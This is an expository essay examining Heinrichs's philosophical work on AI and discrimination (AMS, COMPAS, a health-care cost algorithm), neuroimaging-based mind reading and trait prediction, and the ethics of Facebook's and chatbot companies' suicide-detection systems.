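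Heinrichs's account of discrimination also has an odd consequence. Because it requires something to weigh on both sides, he says that someone who beats up a stranger for belonging to a certain group commits battery, not discrimination. Yet many countries punish such attacks more severely as hate crimes because of how the attacker chose the victim.

### When the rules are missing or disputed

On this account, whether AI can make discrimination worse depends on how much people already agree. If no weighting exists, nobody can yet say that a system discriminates, although its introduction may start an overdue debate. If people accept a rule but disagree about how it applies, critics who call the system discriminatory assume what they need to show.

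This limits the benefit of admitting any group into the definition. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) deals with groups that algorithms create, and finds existing theories of discrimination inadequate for them. For example, a lender's software might reject people who apply late at night. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition excludes these applicants because they are not a socially salient group. Heinrichs's definition admits them as a group, but hardly any society has weighed their interests, so the condition about ω still excludes them. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) separates discrimination from "unfair differentiation", which at least gives critics a name for the problem.

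Heinrichs's example of a disputed rule comes from Austria, where the public employment service, AMS, planned to sort job seekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. The prediction used factors including sex, age, nationality, education and health, and in at least some versions being a woman or disabled lowered the score. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch called the system discriminatory, and the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, rejected the charge. As Heinrichs reads the dispute, AMS thought it unfair to waste money that could help others, while its critics wanted past and present disadvantages to count for more. Deciding whether to call the system discriminatory would not settle that disagreement.

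It was not clear whom a low score would hurt. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* explains that most of the support was meant for people with medium chances. A lower score could therefore make one woman lose her training course by moving her from the middle group to the bottom, and help another get one by moving her from the top group to the middle.

The courts never ruled on the ethical question. Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, a few months before its planned national launch, because it saw no sufficient legal basis for processing the data. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court sided with AMS on 1 September 2025 because advisers could override the system. Eurofound adds that the ruling supports the tool's continued use, but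 according to VOL.AT, AMS had to delete everything in autumn 2020, losing almost all of an investment of about 2.5 million euros, and Kopf does not intend to revive the tool.

The court relied on the advisers' freedom to disagree with the system, but people may not use that freedom. In "No Thoughts Just AI" (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked more than 500 people to choose between job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose applicants from different ethnic groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90 per cent of the time. No real jobs were at stake, so recruiters might be more careful, but the result casts doubt on whether leaving the final decision to a human prevents discrimination.

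### How opacity can hide discrimination

Heinrichs thinks the real danger lies in cases where the rules on discrimination are settled, because epistemic opacity can keep people from finding out whether a system breaks them. To find out, they must know which traits the system uses, where its data came from and how these affected the result.

His first example is COMPAS, a program that courts in several US states use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with arrest records from a county in Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the program had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS denied that the program was biased. Heinrichs concludes that nobody can assess either the accusation or the defence,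 because the company does not fully disclose how it calculates the score.

This overstates what disclosure would achieve. ProPublica measured the errors without knowing the formula. The company replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups, which outsiders could also check. The two sides used different standards of fairness, and researchers have since proved that an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both if the groups have different rearrest rates.

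Suppose a tool flags 60 per cent of the people who will be rearrested in each of two groups, and 60 per cent of those it flags in each group are rearrested. In a group of 1,000 where 500 will be rearrested, it flags 300 of them and 200 others, so it wrongly flags 40 per cent of the people who will not be rearrested. In a group of 1,000 where 300 will be rearrested, it flags 180 of them and 120 others, so it wrongly flags only 17 per cent. Flagged people are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups, but people who will not be rearrested are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. Choosing between these two standards is a question about ω, and publishing the formula would not answer it. Heinrichs acknowledges in a footnote that most of the debate about COMPAS is about its overall effect on groups.

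Opacity matters more when a system uses a *proxy*, a permitted trait that correlates with a forbidden one. A company that is not allowed to select applicants by sex could select them by gaps in employment, which are more common among women. Proxies are easy to find in large datasets, and it is hard to notice when a complex model uses one. An employer can use a proxy deliberately, but a model can also pick one up without anyone intending it.

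Heinrichs's last example concerns data. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that many US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It was meant to find the sickest patients but predicted how much each would cost. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care, so the program rated them as healthier than they were. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

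Heinrichs treats this as a problem of training data, though he notes that it could also count as a problem of proxies. But the cost data were accurate, and the mistake was to predict cost when the aim was to find need. The researchers discovered this mistake because they had unusual access to the program's inputs, predictions and results. They did not have to understand every step inside the program.

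Heinrichs distinguishes between systems that companies keep secret and systems that are too complex for anyone to understand. He calls for both transparency and explainable AI, but the cases of COMPAS and the health program mainly support the call for transparency. With a legal right to the data, independent researchers could expose the problems in both, even if nobody ever made complex models explainable.

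Heinrichs also accepts that algorithms can reveal hidden discrimination. He takes this point from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that human decisions are often opaque too. In one of their examples, managers underrate the women who work for them. A program given data on each employee's sex and later performance can detect that the ratings predict success well for men and badly for women. Without the data on sex, the program would repeat the managers' prejudice.

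According to a chapter on profiling in *Fairness and Nondiscrimination in AI Systems*, edited by Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues (2022), programs are indeed easier in principle to monitor than human intuition, but computer profiling differs from ordinary prejudice mainly in its scale and predictive power. A biased product may screen applicants for hundreds of companies, well beyond the one department that a prejudiced manager affects. AI could therefore make discrimination worse even if everyone understood how it worked, a possibility that Heinrichs leaves out by focusing on opacity.

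### Who decides what the weighting is?

Heinrichs uses a German case, which has since changed direction, to illustrate how weightings shift. Vera Egenberger, who belonged to no church, applied to the Diakonie, the Protestant churches' welfare organisation, for a job on an anti-racism project. The advertisement required church membership, and the Diakonie did not invite her to an interview. In 2018 the EU Court of Justice ruled that church employers may demand membership only if the nature of the job makes it necessary in view of the church's ethos, and that courts must be able to check this. Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided in Egenberger's favour.

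Heinrichs saw this as a new weighting that not everyone yet accepted. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court had supported a Catholic hospital that dismissed a senior doctor for remarrying. Heinrichs concluded that the meaning of discrimination in this area was somewhat indeterminate for the time being.

The Constitutional Court overturned Egenberger's victory on 29 September 2025. According to the Bundestag's *Der Egenberger-Beschluss des BVerfG vom 29. September 2025* (2025), the court held that a membership requirement has more weight the more a post matters to the church's religious identity, and that protection against discrimination should prevail sooner the less the post matters to it. On 21 May 2026 the Labour Court applied this rule and found for the Diakonie, mainly because the job involved representing the organisation, according to the court's statement quoted in Diakonie RWL's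 *Rundschreiben Nr. 7A/2026* (2026).

The churches still face limits on requiring employees to be members. Diakonie Deutschland's *Endgültige Entscheidung des BAG für die Diakonie* (2026) describes the judgment as a decision about a single post, and says that under church rules from 2024 a membership requirement is an exception that needs reasons. In November 2026 the same court ruled against a Catholic employer that had dismissed a pregnancy counsellor for leaving the Church. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Bundesarbeitsgericht* reports that the employer had non-Catholics doing the same work.

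These rulings support Heinrichs's view that the verdict depends on a balance of concerns, but they fit less well with the idea that a society first establishes a weighting and then applies it. An essay in Verfassungsblog's *In Good Faith* (2025) observes that two German courts reached opposite conclusions on the same facts, and that neither seems to have misapplied the law. Heinrichs says that court decisions are only indirect evidence about the ethical concept. But if they show which weighting is established, Egenberger's rejection was discrimination in 2018 and no longer was by 2026, even though the rejection itself had not changed.

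Apartheid is a more serious test. The prison that gave Black men shorts followed a weighting that officials, courts and most white voters accepted. If "established" means "accepted by those in charge", the prison did not discriminate, which is absurd. Heinrichs could reply that the weighting was never established because most South Africans rejected it. But if a weighting needs the agreement of everyone it affects, very few are established, and an opaque system would have few settled rules to undermine.

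"Established" might instead mean "justified". Some of Heinrichs's wording supports this reading, such as his claim that discriminators wrong people through an "inappropriate balancing" of concerns. On this reading, the prison discriminated, whatever its officials believed. But the definition would then mean little more than that discrimination is unjust unequal treatment, and Heinrichs himself calls such definitions uninformative. He would also lose his main argument against the critics of AI, because a system could violate the right weighting before anyone had agreed on it.

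His earlier work offers a partial solution. If persons are ends in themselves, as he argued in 2013, a weighting that denies some people this status is invalid however many people accept it. Reinhardt similarly uses Kant's idea that every person is owed respect to explain why demeaning people is wrong. She adds that treatment can be demeaning even if its victims are used to it or, with an opaque algorithm, don't know about it. Such a limit would rule out apartheid, but it would not decide Egenberger's case, in which neither side denied that the other deserved respect.

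The Humanistische Union, a civil-rights group, criticised the Constitutional Court's decision in *Religionszugehörigkeit und christliche Loyalität bekommt wieder mehr Gewicht* (2025). On Heinrichs's account, the group can call the new weighting unjust, but while that weighting stands, it cannot call a rejection that complies with it discrimination. He would probably answer that the group loses only a word, since it has to give reasons anyway. But calling a practice discrimination can itself give a reason, because it compares the practice with cases that people already condemn, such as a bank that refuses to hire Catholics, and challenges the practice's defenders to explain the difference.

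## What may AI be used to find out about people's minds?

Heinrichs would allow AI to search people's online posts for signs of suicidal thoughts, provided that outsiders evaluate the system and its operators keep the results confidential. On brain data, he has mainly asked what AI *can* find out. In 2022 he and two colleagues concluded that scientists had been reading minds for about twenty years, though in a much more modest sense than the phrase suggests.

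### What counts as reading a mind

Some neuroscientists and journalists have predicted that brain scanners will soon read minds, and others have dismissed the idea as hype. In *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (2022), Charles Rathkopf, Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs and Bert Heinrichs point out that neither side has said clearly what would count as success. They think the idea fascinates people because we normally learn the details of another person's thoughts through speech, writing or sign language, which all use symbols with agreed meanings, and mind reading seems to bypass those symbols.

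Their test case is a simple experiment, roughly like one that James Haxby and colleagues published in 2001. People in a scanner look at pictures, half showing faces and half showing houses. A program learns from labelled scans which patterns of brain activity go with which kind of picture. It then correctly identifies the kind of picture from new, unlabelled scans more than 90 per cent of the time.

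Rathkopf and colleagues count this as mind reading because it meets four conditions:

- It reveals mental content, here what someone is seeing.
- It does so by predicting something about the experiment, here the kind of picture on the screen.
- During the test, the prediction does not depend on the person intentionally producing words or other conventional symbols.
- The program that makes the prediction uses only data from the brain.

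The third condition excludes technology that reveals what someone thinks only through an agreed code. For example, a patient with advanced ALS, a disease that destroys control of the muscles, might answer a doctor's questions by counting backwards for "yes" and imagining a calm lake for "no", while a sensor measures activity in a language area of the brain. The fourth condition excludes a program that also uses how quickly someone pressed a button.

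The neuroscientists Frank Tong and Michael Pratte would call the experiment with faces and houses "brain reading" rather than mind reading. For them, mind reading must recover something private, which an observer could not have guessed by glancing at the picture. Rathkopf and colleagues reply that nobody could check a prediction about something completely private, and that any cut-off for how hard the guess must be would be arbitrary. They treat the difference between a dull experiment and an impressive one as a matter of degree.

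They consider an experiment more proficient if it distinguishes more alternatives, the test differs more from the training, the thoughts depend less on what the researchers show the person, and the program relies less on background knowledge. Improving one of these often worsens another. One team trained a program on blind people and tested it on sighted people, an unusually large difference between training and test, but used only four categories of sound. Another team's program chose among 1,705 labels for film scenes, but it needed a database of word meanings so that it wouldn't rate "station wagon" as more probable than "car".

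Rathkopf and colleagues therefore expect slow, piecemeal progress rather than a breakthrough. They also think that people can always have thoughts too complex for a given experiment to tell apart. Someone looking at a chair may think only that it is a chair, or may think of who designed it and when. Each new kind of content requires an elaborate experiment, so reading a person's mind will always take more effort than asking them.

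*Mind captioning*, a 2025 paper by Tomoyasu Horikawa, describes a program that turned brain activity into written descriptions while six people watched short videos in a scanner. The descriptions matched the right video out of 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance. When people only remembered a video, accuracy was nearly 40 per cent for the best participants. This meets all four conditions, and the test with remembered videos depends much less on what is in front of the person.

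Erin Kunz and colleagues worked with four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the brain. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), they reported decoding sentences that the participants only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The participants produced these words deliberately, so under the third condition this does not count as mind reading. But the system also picked up some numbers while participants silently counted shapes on a screen. They were using conventional symbols, probably on purpose, but were not trying to communicate. It is unclear whether this counts as mind reading under the definition, although it is the case in which privacy matters most.

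Rathkopf and colleagues doubted that worries about privacy explain the fascination with mind reading, since people volunteer for experiments and scanners are too bulky for secret use. Their argument does not cover an implant that someone uses every day. Its user has agreed to communicate through it, which is different from agreeing to have every silent word decoded. Kunz's team tested one safeguard, a password that the user has to imagine saying before decoding begins, and the system recognised it more than 98 per cent of the time.

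### Predicting what a person is like

In "Der vorhersagbare Mensch" ("The Predictable Human Being", 2021), Eickhoff and Heinrichs review research on using machine learning to predict cognitive abilities, personality traits and mental illness, and discuss the opportunities and risks.

The clearest opportunity is medical. According to Helmholtz's *Brain research*, Eickhoff's methods are more likely to help doctors diagnose depression and dementia early than to replace job interviews with scans, though that might happen one day. In *DGPPN-Kongress 2021*, which introduced the journal issue containing the article, the psychiatrist Thomas Pollmächer (2021) called the use of AI in diagnosis and treatment probably the most fascinating prospect of digital technology in his field, but also the most worrying. He asked whether machines that measure what people think and feel would make the human being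 meaningless as a subject.

Other risks arise outside medicine. *Neuroimaging-based prediction of mental traits* (Eickhoff and Langner, 2019) names personnel management, education and criminal law as fields where such predictions could gain influence, and expects individual, economic and public interests to conflict. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Ethical implications of medical AI* describes the methods as still in development but expects the first uses in courts, assessments and personnel selection in the foreseeable future.

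How worrying this is depends partly on how accurate the predictions are. *Weak and unstable prediction of personality from the structural connectome* tested how well maps of the brain's nerve connections predict individual scores, using various methods of analysis. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged about 0.15 for cognition and about 0.02 for personality, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If an employer used such a scan to pick the more able of two applicants, and scores followed the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.15 would lead to the right choice about 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. The scan would be practically useless for predicting personality.

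Combining several kinds of scan works much better, at least for cognition. In a 2025 article on "multimodal stacking", Alina Tetereva and colleagues added recordings of brain activity at rest and during tasks, and reached correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.5, the employer would choose correctly two times out of three. An ordinary reasoning test would still be cheaper and better, since the programs are trying to predict scores on such tests. But if an employer believes in the scan, an applicant wrongly rated as slow still loses the job.

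Researchers can also make such predictions without a scanner. In *Multimodal MRI marker of cognition*, a study of volunteers in the UK Biobank health database, information about people's mental health predicted their general cognitive ability with a correlation of 0.31. That is twice the figure for the maps of nerve connections, although the two studies examined different groups of people.

### Facebook's search for users at risk

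Social media posts are easier to collect than brain scans and often contain intimate details. In *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, Halsband and Heinrichs (2022) ask whether a private company may use AI to search such posts for signs of suicidal thoughts. They assume that most suicides result from pathological conditions and that people in a suicidal crisis should receive help. They do not discuss whether suicide can ever be a free choice.

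Facebook began using such a system in 2017. Users could already report worrying posts to a review team, and Facebook trained the system on the team's decisions, including those on false alarms. The system first looked for words and phrases associated with suicidal thoughts. Facebook later added more advanced text analysis and other clues, such as the time of day and friends' reactions. The system searched for posts that nobody had reported, and it moved the most urgent reports to the front of the team's queue. Facebook then showed the user helplines or, if an attempt seemed imminent, contacted the local emergency services.

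Halsband and Heinrichs treat this as a question about beneficence. Beauchamp and Childress, whose four principles include it, hold that X normally has a duty to rescue Y if X knows the relevant facts and five conditions are met:

1. Y could lose life, health or something else of basic importance, or suffer serious damage to it.
2. Preventing this requires X to act, alone or with others.
3. The action will probably succeed.
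4. It involves no significant risk, cost or burden for X.
5. Y stands to gain more than X is likely to lose.

In the first of two imaginary cases, Alice crosses a deserted bridge and sees Bob standing on the wrong side of the railing. She talks to him until he climbs back, and later takes him to a psychiatric hospital. The case meets all five conditions, since Bob's life is in danger, nobody else is there, and talking to him is little burden to her. She would have no duty to help him if he were going to injure her seriously.

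In the second case, Dave runs a company that maintains bridges and monitors them by camera. He sees Carol climb over a railing. He has to call the emergency services, as any citizen would. But he does not have to watch the bridges constantly for people in danger or keep staff ready to rescue them, because nobody can expect a private company to invest in that. He might have to tilt a camera if this did not interfere with his work. Installing a different camera system would be the state's job.

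Halsband and Heinrichs think Facebook is in Dave's position. It must alert the authorities when it learns of a case, but it has no duty to search for cases. They consider several reasons for a stronger duty and find none sufficient. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described the system as a tool for friends and community. Friends do owe each other more than strangers, but millions of users who have never met are not friends in this sense. Facebook would also owe more if it caused suicidal thoughts, but Halsband and Heinrichs find the evidence too weak. Studies link such thoughts only to "problematic" use, and bullying or lack of sleep might explain the link. Facebook can also notice a crisis unusually early, but they argue that this ability alone does not create a duty.

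Their argument from cost is weaker than it looks. The fourth condition concerns the burden on a particular rescuer, and by 2022 Facebook had already built its system and could easily afford to run it. Halsband and Heinrichs answer that private companies in general cannot be expected to spend so much. But one company can have a duty that others lack, just as someone who owns a lifeboat can have a duty that other people on the beach lack. The third condition gives a better reason for doubt, because Facebook has not disclosed enough for outsiders to judge whether its interventions probably prevent suicides.

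### Who is entitled to help?

Halsband and Heinrichs use another version of Dave to test whether Facebook deserves praise if it does more than duty requires. This Dave buys better cameras at his own expense, has staff watch them around the clock and drives to the bridges himself instead of calling the emergency services. He means well, but he lacks the skills of a rescue worker, and he learns things that most people would want to keep private. Firefighters learn such things too, but they have a duty of confidentiality. Dave should have offered his cameras and his knowledge to the public authorities.

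Good intentions and a willingness to pay are therefore not enough, and Halsband and Heinrichs ask who is *entitled* to help. Suicide prevention is often paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's wishes or actions for their own good. Halsband and Heinrichs accept such paternalism where illness has already restricted a person's autonomy. Following Beauchamp and Childress, they also require that there be no morally better alternative and that the intervention restrict autonomy as little as possible. From these requirements they derive conditions for companies and governments.

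Independent experts must be able to compare the system with established questionnaires and check whether it works equally well for different groups, since false alarms could mainly affect minorities. Facebook could disclose its algorithm to a competent authority instead of publishing it, as drug companies do with new medicines.

The company must also guarantee confidentiality. Its reviewers should keep the names of people at risk secret, as health workers do, and its terms of use might state that it may call the emergency services. This last suggestion fits badly with Heinrichs's theory of consent, which requires both sides to share an understanding of how an action will affect the person. Few people who accept a long list of terms expect that doing so could lead to a police visit. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that an officer had made a woman undergo a mental health check after an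 alert from Facebook, although she repeatedly said she did not intend to harm herself.

Public bodies also have a duty to create the right conditions. Officials and company staff could work together in a protected setting, though Halsband and Heinrichs concede that this may intrude too far into a private company. Enforceable confidentiality rules and independent evaluation might achieve the same. In the EU, data protection law kept Facebook from using the system at all, which they criticise as an "all-or-nothing position".

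### Do such interventions help?

The philosopher Michael Cholbi accepts that paternalism can justify suicide prevention in principle, but doubts that it often does in practice. In *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention*, on the Blog of the APA, he argues that it does so only if the person is likely to attempt suicide, the measure works better than one the person agrees to, and the measure improves the person's life as a whole.

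The first is hard to establish because suicide is rare, even among people with known risk factors. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in serious danger, and a program finds 800 of them but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The program would raise about 10,800 alerts, and more than nine in ten would be false. That may be acceptable if an alert leads to a message with a helpline number, but not if it leads to a visit from the police.

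On the second point, Cholbi cites an analysis of more than 1,100 trials, which found that the most common treatments do not significantly reduce suicide attempts or deaths. He also reports evidence that people benefit more from help they have agreed to. On the third, he warns that compulsory hospital treatment can cause trauma, stigma and loss of work, some of which may increase the risk of suicide later.

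Halsband and Heinrichs's demand for independent evaluation addresses the first problem, but they focus on how well the system identifies people and say little about what happens to them afterwards. An evaluation would have to cover the response as well, because a system could find everyone at risk and still do harm if the response frightened them away from seeking help.

They also think there is probably no morally better alternative to limiting people's autonomy in this way. Prothro proposes one in *Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence* (2025). A program would analyse public posts but alert only the user, who could then call a helpline, the emergency services or a trusted person. It would inform doctors only if the user had agreed beforehand. Prothro developed the idea in response to Samaritans Radar, an app that a British suicide prevention charity launched in 2014. It alerted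 Twitter users when someone they followed seemed suicidal. It did so without that person's consent, and a bully could have used it to find a victim. The charity withdrew the app after protests. This supports Halsband and Heinrichs on confidentiality and shows that experience in suicide prevention does not by itself entitle an organisation to help in this way.

Prothro's proposal would miss people who ignore the alert, including some in immediate danger. Calling the emergency services without consent may still be the least bad option for them. Asking for consent restricts autonomy less for most others, and by Halsband and Heinrichs's own standard it should come first.

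Companies that run chatbots now face the same question. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Its earlier post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) stated that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, under which trained staff review signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats and may alert the parents. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes a program that scans conversations with its chatbot Claude and displays a banner pointing to sources of help. These companies are closer to Alice's position than Facebook was, because the person is already talking to their product, which has to answer. This strengthens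 their duty to respond well but does not settle whether they may tell anyone else.

### Who takes part in neuroethics?

In February 2026, Heinrichs and ten co-authors published "Neuroethics—status quo and future perspectives", an update of a 2018 review. According to the abstract on the Institute for Science and Ethics page, neuroethicists increasingly ask which social groups are over- or underrepresented in brain research and in the ethical debate about it, and what researchers overlook as a result. Heinrichs and his co-authors want the field to pay more attention to different cultures and to make research more inclusive and participatory, so that the people affected help shape studies. In suicide prevention, for example, people who have survived a crisis could tell developers which kinds of response they would have accepted.

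Several of the authors also work together in the Research Hub Neuroethics (RHUNE), which Heinrichs heads. The University of Mannheim (2024) announced that the German research ministry would give it about one million euros over four years. Its partners are Forschungszentrum Jülich, the Charité hospital in Berlin, the University of Mannheim and the FernUniversität in Hagen. They organise conferences, workshops and retreats, support young researchers and offer a contact point for people outside universities. Philipp Kellmeyer, who is responsible for involving the public, said that German neuroethics had been poorly organised and had depended mainly on individuals and their research groups.

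Heinrichs has also discussed these subjects on television and radio. The Institute for Science and Ethics' *Neuroethics* page lists a conversation about "mind reading" on the WDR programme *Aktuelle Stunde* on 19 August 2023. It also lists a Deutschlandfunk discussion with the science journalists Ranga Yogeshwar and Piotr Heller about whether AI in everyday life brings more opportunities or risks.

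One of RHUNE's concerns is brain-measuring devices that companies sell directly to consumers, outside the rules for medical products. Kellmeyer warned that these devices are not tested enough, that buyers may be misled about what the devices can do, and that some could send brain data to the manufacturer. He considers it an open question whether AI can draw far-reaching conclusions about mental states from such data, and whether people therefore need special rights to mental privacy.
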